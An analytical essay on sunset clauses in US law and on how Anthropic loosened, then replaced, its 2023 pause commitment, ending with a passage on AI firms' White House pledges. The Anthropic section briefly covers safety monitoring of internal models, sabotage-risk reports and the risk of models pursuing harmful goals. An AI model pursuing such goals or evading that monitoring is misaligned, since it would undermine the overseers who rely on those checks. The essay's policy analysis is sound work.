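A 1972 federal law ended each government advisory committee after two years unless somebody renewed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, the Colorado branch of Common Cause, a public interest group, then refined and popularised the idea. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 19 states followed in 1977. By 1982, 36 states had sunset laws for agencies or boards, usually with terms of four to twelve years and an evaluation before each renewal.

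Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, surveyed these states in 1988 and 1989. He found that the reviews had closed some agencies but, more importantly, had changed how the surviving ones worked. Daniels (1994) reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that Kearney counted 325 closures by January 1989. Common Cause had already counted 271 by 1982, so most closures came in the first six years. Florida closed 90 agencies under its law but created 104 new ones.

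By the time of Kearney's survey, twelve of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. He found that reviews took a lot of time and money, organised interests lobbied hard, few ordinary citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than people had hoped. All twelve states except Illinois had legislatures poorly equipped for detailed reviews, which are difficult for part-time members with few professional staff. Research that Daniels cites found that weak legislatures had also been the most likely to adopt sunset laws, because they wanted more control over state agencies. Alabama's legislature seems to have scheduled more reviews than it could seriously carry out.

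South Carolina's auditors completed 117 reviews in 20 years and recommended closing 15 agencies or programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). The legislature closed two minor ones, and in 1998 it ended the reviews because they cost far more than they saved. In a 2001 survey of 45 states, 32 had tried a sunset process and only 16 still had one.

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews that eleven states carried out between 2005 and 2014. The legislatures let 104 (21%) of the boards or laws expire. Ohio accounted for 79 of these, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was 11%, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware let none expire in 48 reviews.

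A low closure rate could mean that reviewers rubber-stamp renewals or that most agencies deserve to continue, so the changes made at renewal are better evidence. In a sample of reports that Baugus and Bose warn is not scientific, legislatures renewed seven boards or laws with significant changes and five without, closed two, and put off a decision on another. About half of these reviews led to significant changes, but the sample is too small to support a general estimate.

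### The threat of closure

Baugus and Bose suspected at first that legislators used sunset reviews mainly to extract donations and favours from regulated professions. They found only weak signs of this. For example, most of the deciding committees were no more partisan than the legislature as a whole. They concluded that an end date is mainly a bargaining tool. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor runs it, and the legislature can usually punish it only by cutting its budget or its parent department's. If the agency will close without a new law, its managers have to take the legislature's wishes seriously. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive.

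The threat of expiry works only if agencies occasionally close. Texas let its dental board expire when the board failed to compromise with another board on the legislature's terms.

Evidence on the wider effects is less convincing. An economist's dissertation that Baugus and Bose cite found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than other states, but the difference could be due to chance. In *An iridescent sunset* (2025), the economists Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt used about 60 years of data and associated sunset laws with a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for laws that mostly required reviews of licensing boards and small agencies. Quandt acknowledges in his summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, that the effect is much smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states. He thinks any gains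 came early, as the first reviews closed a backlog of useless agencies and the survivors then learned how to pass. The decline in closures after 1982 is consistent with this.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a study of all fifty states, found that sunsets reduced the amount of regulation more than any other kind of review did. The rules lost could include useful safeguards as well as outdated rules.

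### Texas

Texas has kept its sunset process since 1977 and gives it more staff and structure than most states did. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. According to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), an agency first evaluates itself, and the commission's permanent staff then investigate it and publish recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing, votes on the recommendations and sends them to the legislature as a bill. If no bill passes, the agency closes, though it may take up to a year to wind down. The commission reviews most of the 134 bodies on its schedule every twelve years, so about 22 come up in each two-year cycle.

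The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions. Since 2001 it has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, although it has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure.

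The Texas Lottery Commission shows how a deliberate expiry can work. Reviewers found that its members had been passive and had no clear plan for the agency. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass the bill that would have continued the commission, and a separate law gave the lottery to the state's licensing department, so regulation continued without the commission.

In 2019 Texas nearly stopped regulating plumbing by accident. The House and Senate passed different bills to continue the plumbing board but, according to the commission's account, ran out of time to reconcile them. Texas legislators normally pass a "sunset safety net bill" to keep a long list of agencies running, but they left the plumbing board out of it, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019). Both the board and the state's plumbing law were due to end that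 September. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers meant for disasters to suspend the expiry, arguing that Texas still needed plumbers to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey, which struck in 2017. The legislature renewed the board in 2021.

Even an experienced reviewing body could not prevent an accidental lapse, because the legislature still had to pass a bill. The governor's rescue also suggests that a short lapse can increase executive power if only the executive can act in time.

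*Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) found that agencies with more influence and public support could more easily resist change during sunset review. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use the renewal bills to expand government, since legislators must pass one to keep an agency.

### Tax breaks that keep expiring

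The interest groups have more to gain when the expiring law gives them money. Kysar, who doubts that sunsets improve legislators' information, has argued that expiring tax breaks give members of Congress repeated chances to collect campaign contributions. A company can stop lobbying for a tax break once it is permanent, but it has to lobby again each time a temporary one is about to expire.

The tax credit for business research fits her account. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Congress also had a budgetary reason to keep it temporary, because official estimates count the cost of a temporary tax break only until it expires. Neither reason has much to do with learning whether the credit increased research. In 1995 Congress let the credit lapse for a year and never restored it for that period, even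 though the credit had wealthy supporters.

Kysar's argument applies most directly to laws that companies want to keep. If an AI law protected developers from lawsuits, they would ask Congress to renew it before it expired. If the law imposed safety tests, they might offer to support renewal in exchange for weaker tests.

### The assault weapons ban

The 1994 federal assault weapons ban also covered magazines that held more than ten rounds. It was due to expire in September 2004 unless both houses of Congress passed an extension and President George W. Bush signed it.

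The original act required the attorney general to study its effects. The criminologist Christopher Koper, whose research the Justice Department funded, concluded in 2004 that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. One reason was that the ban exempted weapons and magazines made before it took effect, and Americans still owned millions of them. Ten years was long enough to test the ban as written, but too short to show its effects after the old magazines had worn out.

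There is little sign that this research decided the outcome. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. Bush had said he would sign an extension but did not press Congress to pass one, and the House never held a vote. The ban lapsed, and companies could again sell the weapons. The House passed a new ban in 2022, but the Senate did not vote on it.

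If the 1994 ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to win a repeal vote in a Senate where a majority had just supported keeping it. Because the ban had an end date, they won without repealing it. Coffee and Breyer feared this outcome, but someone who thinks the ban did little good will see it as a sunset working properly.

### Surveillance powers

Sixteen of the surveillance provisions in the PATRIOT Act were due to end in December 2005. Congress held hearings, passed two short extensions, and in March 2006 made fourteen of the provisions permanent. It set new end dates for the other two, which it renewed several times up to 2011.

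One of the two provisions let investigators demand business records. The government was secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Many of the legislators who voted for renewal did not know this, so they could not review the programme. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed it in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

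The powers next expired on 1 June 2015 and lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that ended the mass collection of telephone records. By then, legislators knew how the government used the power, and the government needed their votes to keep it. The powers lapsed again in March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, allows intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. This also captures messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search them for an American's messages without a warrant. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Before the 2024 vote, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended requiring court approval for such searches.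 The House rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212, but Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law.

The number of FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The fall began before the 2024 law, when the FBI was tightening its own procedures. The approaching expiry date probably gave it another reason to tighten them, since Congress was considering stricter rules.

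The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years. In April 2026, members of both parties who wanted a warrant requirement opposed a longer renewal, and Congress extended the law by ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). More short extensions followed. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and after that Democrats opposed any extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). An extension failed in the House, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

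The collection of messages did not stop, because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time and the law keeps each approval in force for its full term even if Section 702 has lapsed. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. This gives Congress time to argue about warrants without an immediate loss of intelligence, but it removes much of the pressure to agree.

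In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled the matter.

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the oversight board's Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions. A law that relies on independent review at each renewal also has to protect the reviewers between renewals.

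### Chemical plants and cyber attacks

From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security regulated security at plants that held chemicals terrorists might steal or blow up. By 2023, the rules covered about 3,200 plants. Congress had always authorised the programme temporarily and had renewed it repeatedly. Federal auditors had examined it several times.

The authority was due to end on 27 July 2023. The House passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1. Just before the summer break, Senate leaders tried to pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, arguing that Congress should do more to identify programmes that duplicate one another. The leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, but that would have used scarce time, and they let the programme lapse.

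The department could no longer inspect the plants, enforce their security plans or check workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme. Even the industry's main trade association had supported renewal, so opposition from companies does not explain the lapse. Almost everybody in Congress supported the programme, but too few members made it a priority.

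The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber attacks with the government or each other. It expired on 30 September 2025, just as a dispute over the federal budget shut down much of the government. Congress restored it that November in the bill that ended the shutdown. It has since lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary funding bill then moved its expiry date from the end of September 2026 to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

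The White House and a coalition of 35 industry groups want a long renewal of the law, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they wanted one too. But Paul now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, and he insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

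Supporters have looked for other bills that could include the renewal. The industry coalition wants it in the defence bill. A draft federal AI bill would have extended the law until the autumn of 2035 and blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In early December, the law was still due to expire on 11 December. Each short extension has prevented another lapse, but none has resolved the dispute about free speech or changed how the law works.

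### Why some reviews succeed

The table compares the federal cases with the Texas process.

| Law or programme | Who examined it | Effect of a missed date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agencies | Permanent staff and a commission that drafts a bill | Up to a year to wind down | Mostly renewal, often with changes |
| Weapons ban | Researchers, with no duty on Congress to respond | Sales became legal at once | Lapse |
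| PATRIOT Act powers | An independent board, after a leak | Investigations already under way could continue | Reform in 2015, lapse in 2020 |
| Section 702 | The same board, before the 2024 renewal | Collection continues under the court's approval | Renewals with changes, then lapse in 2026 |
| Chemical security | Federal auditors | Inspections stopped at once | Lapse |
| Cybersecurity law | Federal auditors | Legal protection for new sharing stopped | Two lapses and short extensions |

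Experts examined every one of these laws, so expert study was not enough. In Texas the reviewers' findings become a bill that the legislature must deal with by a known date, while in Congress the studies were not tied to a vote. Romano's proposal for an automatic vote in both houses would have helped most with the chemical security programme, where one objection blocked a vote that supporters would almost certainly have won. It would have helped less with Section 702, because the House voted and the extension failed.

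Staggered expiry dates help reviewers work carefully. Texas examines about eleven agencies a year, whereas Congress puts end dates on a very large share of its laws, as Gersen points out, and many of them expire together at the end of the budget year. Shared dates have the advantage that legislators can extend several laws in a single funding bill. The cybersecurity law has survived this way, while the chemical security programme expired in July, when no such bill was available. But legislators voting on a funding bill are deciding whether to keep the government open, so they hardly reconsider the smaller laws inside it.

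To be renewed, a law also needs somebody who will suffer politically if it lapses. Intelligence agencies can warn of an attack and brief legislators in secret, and they have usually obtained renewal. Chemical security rules protect the possible victims of an attack that may never happen, and those people don't know who they are. Even organised beneficiaries can fail to get a law renewed if one well-placed opponent wants something in return, as the companies that rely on the cybersecurity law have found.

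The surveillance reforms of 2015 are the best federal evidence in favor of expiry dates. Congress had new information about how the government used its powers, and the agencies that wanted renewal had to accept limits to get it. But AI companies that wanted a safety law to lapse would have little reason to reveal anything that made renewal look necessary. Legislators could require these companies to report to the reviewers throughout the law's life, and could keep the safety duties in force for a year after a missed deadline.

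Legislatures can also order reviews without threatening to end a law. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. But a later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text after 90% of their reviews. The results depended heavily on how seriously each administration took the task. An end date puts more pressure on an unwilling government to respond to a review, but the public loses the law if the legislature is deadlocked.

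## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Company boards seldom face the deadlock that makes useful laws lapse, and a company's safety policy stays in force until its directors change it. This was the case when Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023. The company loosened the surrounding rules in small steps and dropped the promise in February 2026. Nine months later, it delayed training its next model and held back the release of others, although no promise required it to.

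### The original promise

Anthropic built the first version of its RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher ones largely blank, because the models that would need them were several generations away. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Without that promise, a model could have reached a level with no written rules.

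Version 1.0 had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met this description. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

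Anthropic never expected to meet the hardest requirements alone, and counted on governments to act before models reached the highest levels. In 2026 it reported that governments had mostly not done so.

### Small changes in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found four small breaches of the policy's wording. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The policy also required tests to show that models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but in one field the tests were not designed to show this. The company judged that the breaches had not made its models much riskier, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

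In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. It replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because nobody could measure the margin with confidence. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far from a dangerous threshold. Other changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

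The escape clause, a footnote, became much broader. Under the new wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that the footnote made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

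The changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, records that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance. The company explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its policy page mentions the new promise but not that Anthropic dropped the old one.

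Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Among insiders, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a foreign state's control. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by jailbreaking it than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one. Later that month, it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

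### The February 2026 rewrite

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for dropping the promise. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. In its view, if a responsible company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

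Anthropic also cited inconclusive results from its capability tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that it could not build future safeguards alone. It rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Version 2 already had an escape clause that Anthropic could use if it decided that a competitor was about to pass a particular threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to lobby for regulation. By amending the policy instead, Anthropic gained the same freedom without having to make that judgment about a competitor.

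On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It had determined that the model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed this threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its later and more capable models, so outsiders would still get some of the analysis, but the company no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

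### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its unconditional promises are fairly modest and include keeping its ASL-3 protections. Security against thieves backed by a powerful state is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second case, Anthropic would delay its own models until its safeguards were at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Anthropic also admits that it will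 often know too little about competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of its own goals, many with target dates, that the company describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to find jailbreaks for its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic, by its own assessment, met this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

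The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report covers some models that only the company's staff use. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

The next table compares the versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current one in early December.

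| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | 3.0 (24 February 2026) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | If safeguards for the next level are not ready | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors are safer | As in 3.0, with a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
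| Escape clause | Extreme emergency | A competitor nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | As in 3.0 |
| Tests for future levels | Defined one level ahead | Promise abandoned, according to the changelog for 2.1 | Arguments for safety replace lists of safeguards for future levels | As in 3.0 |
| Amendment | Board approves after consulting the trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves in consultation with the trust | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |

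### GovAI's assessment

Karnofsky expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post on the rewrite, he acknowledged that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably.

Williams and Freund were mainly concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have attracted public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. They doubted that a Risk Report admitting a high risk but defending the release would provoke a similar reaction. They also feared that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's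 would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

They think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They also note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

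In Anthropic's favour, they point out that it did not lower any existing safeguard and that no other leading developer explains its decisions about internal models so systematically. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer an open admission that it would not keep the promise.

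Williams and Freund's comparison leaves out the option of keeping the promise and letting an outsider decide whether the escape clause applied. Karnofsky had practical objections to giving outsiders that much influence, but this option would have reduced the temptation that worries Williams and Freund. They also say they were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

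### Who can rewrite the policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. They also decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to proceed with a model, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy. They can therefore propose changing a rule that they find inconvenient to apply. The board must approve any change, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust only has to be consulted.

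In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But the policy does not protect these powers from amendment, just as New Zealand's section 268 does not protect itself, so the board could remove them after only consulting the trust.

The trust's main influence is its role in choosing the board, which Anthropic described in the documents it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), the trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Directors who ignored the trust's advice on the safety policy could lose their seats, but only after the policy change had taken effect.

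Fortune also reports that the seven founders control almost all other decisions through their holding company, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. According to Fortune, the founders' control ends once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

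Ordinary shareholders have almost no control, so they cannot vote out a board that delays a profitable model. This does not stop the directors from weakening the safety policy themselves, and investors who dislike a delay can still sell their shares.

### The threshold Anthropic declared met

The policy's one remaining AI research threshold became important within months. Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

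Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The 8 July revision excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady or slows for other reasons. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, a week after that change, and estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations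 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Outsiders could not easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its share-offering documents to state that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner quotes the company as saying it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement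 on the company's news or policy pages.

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its reports on that work. Anthropic must pause only if one of its promises that depend on competitors also applies. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have called for security against state-backed thieves, and for a pause if Anthropic could not provide it.

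### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic was slowing down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he now thinks the field must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

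Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, because they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages on both restrictions from Amodei's essay. For the pause on general release, Amodei gives an end condition but no date.

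The widely reported six-week delay applies to training. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company might extend this delay if it was unhappy with its progress on safety and security by then. Some coverage merged the delay with the release pause, which Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, correctly reported as a separate measure.

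More than 100 Anthropic employees, including several senior leaders from the teams that build models, are moving to safety and security work. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research on later ones. Amodei wants legislation that would require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, among other rules.

Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, points out that it was also the company's first major public decision about a model since its shares began trading earlier that month. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of a delay's long-term cost.

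The announcement followed months of criticism. More than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some critics will therefore see the pause as a response to public pressure. If they are right, it would also show that such pressure can work.

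The pause suggests that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model even when no rule forces it to, but it doesn't show that the old promise was unnecessary. Six weeks is far shorter than the pause of possibly several years that Karnofsky feared under the old policy, and Anthropic alone decides when its classifiers are good enough. Anthropic's policy page, as updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current, so the company had not written the release pause or the 14-day wait into its policy. It can end either without amending the policy. Amodei wrote that he hopes to formalise such steps over time.

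### Learning or competitive pressure

Some of the changes clearly reflect experience. Anthropic couldn't have known in 2023 that testing every three months would lead to rushed tests, or that its evidence on biological risk would be so inconclusive. It also fixed ambiguities that readers had pointed out, and the trust's new powers constrained the company further.

Anthropic gave competitive pressure as the main reason for the rewrite. It is less clear whether the company relaxed its rules because they were bad or because they were about to constrain it. The timing suggests that the second reason played a part. Anthropic's promise to define future tests would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 when it first applied ASL-3, and it abandoned that promise less than two months beforehand. It exempted more insiders from the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet that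 standard. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule the threshold out.

One innocent explanation for this pattern is that people study a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so that is when they find its faults. But if that were the whole explanation, finding faults should have tightened burdensome safeguards about as often as it loosened them. Anthropic did tighten some thresholds. In May 2026, for example, it lowered the harm required to meet its threshold for novel biological weapons from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. But the same revision raised the capability required, so that a model now had to be able to substitute for scarce world-class experts.

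Overall, Anthropic added duties to report, explain and accept review, and removed duties to stop. Competition and learning probably both contributed. Reporting puts a company at less of a disadvantage than stopping does, and Anthropic had learned that it could report reliably but could not say with confidence when it should stop.

### What a stricter amendment rule would have changed

If version 2.2 had been unamendable, the finding of 10 November would have forced Anthropic to stop until it could protect its models from state-backed thieves. The company might therefore never have made the finding. It could easily have justified waiting for more data, because METR's estimate was 1.97, the threshold was 2, and much of the evidence was private. Under the current policy, Anthropic declared the threshold met before it thought any single model had crossed it. This fits Karnofsky's argument that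 companies assess risk more honestly when an unfavourable answer has milder consequences for them. But Anthropic made the declaration in a share-offering document, where US securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, which weakens this support for his argument. An unamendable rule would at least need an outsider to decide when it applies.

A rule requiring Anthropic to publish any weakening of its policy 90 days before it took effect would have been easier to comply with. The exemption for insiders would have started in August 2025, so the company would have had to meet the older security standard in May 2025 or postpone the models concerned. Version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May 2026. Until then, any model that could do an entry-level researcher's work would still have needed a full argument that Anthropic had made it acceptably safe. The delay would not have preserved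 the promise to pause, because the company's reasons for dropping it would have been the same in May 2026. It would have given critics time to respond before the change, though somebody would have had to decide which revisions weakened the policy.

Requiring the trust's consent might have changed less than it seems, because the trust elects most of the directors and may well have supported the rewrite. The requirement would matter most if a later board wanted to remove the trust's own powers over Risk Reports and reviewers. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the trust's advice on an amendment. If it did, outsiders could see whether the trust, the only body in the process without a direct stake in the company's shares, had objected.

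## Which voluntary pledges were kept, in AI and in other industries?

Anthropic's promise to pause was one of many voluntary pledges by AI companies. Researchers have checked how well companies kept some of these pledges. Chemical makers, banks, oil companies and biologists have made comparable promises that go back further.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect the models' weights, to share information about risks and to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound.

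*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scores the 16 signatories using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the evidence period ended.

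A score of zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, but it may still have done so. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models of their own, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared information with governments, and this result is harder to excuse.

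The companies did best on commitments that already suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business. If so, even a high score would be weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies and, apart from one commitment on public reporting, had not asked them to publish evidence of compliance.

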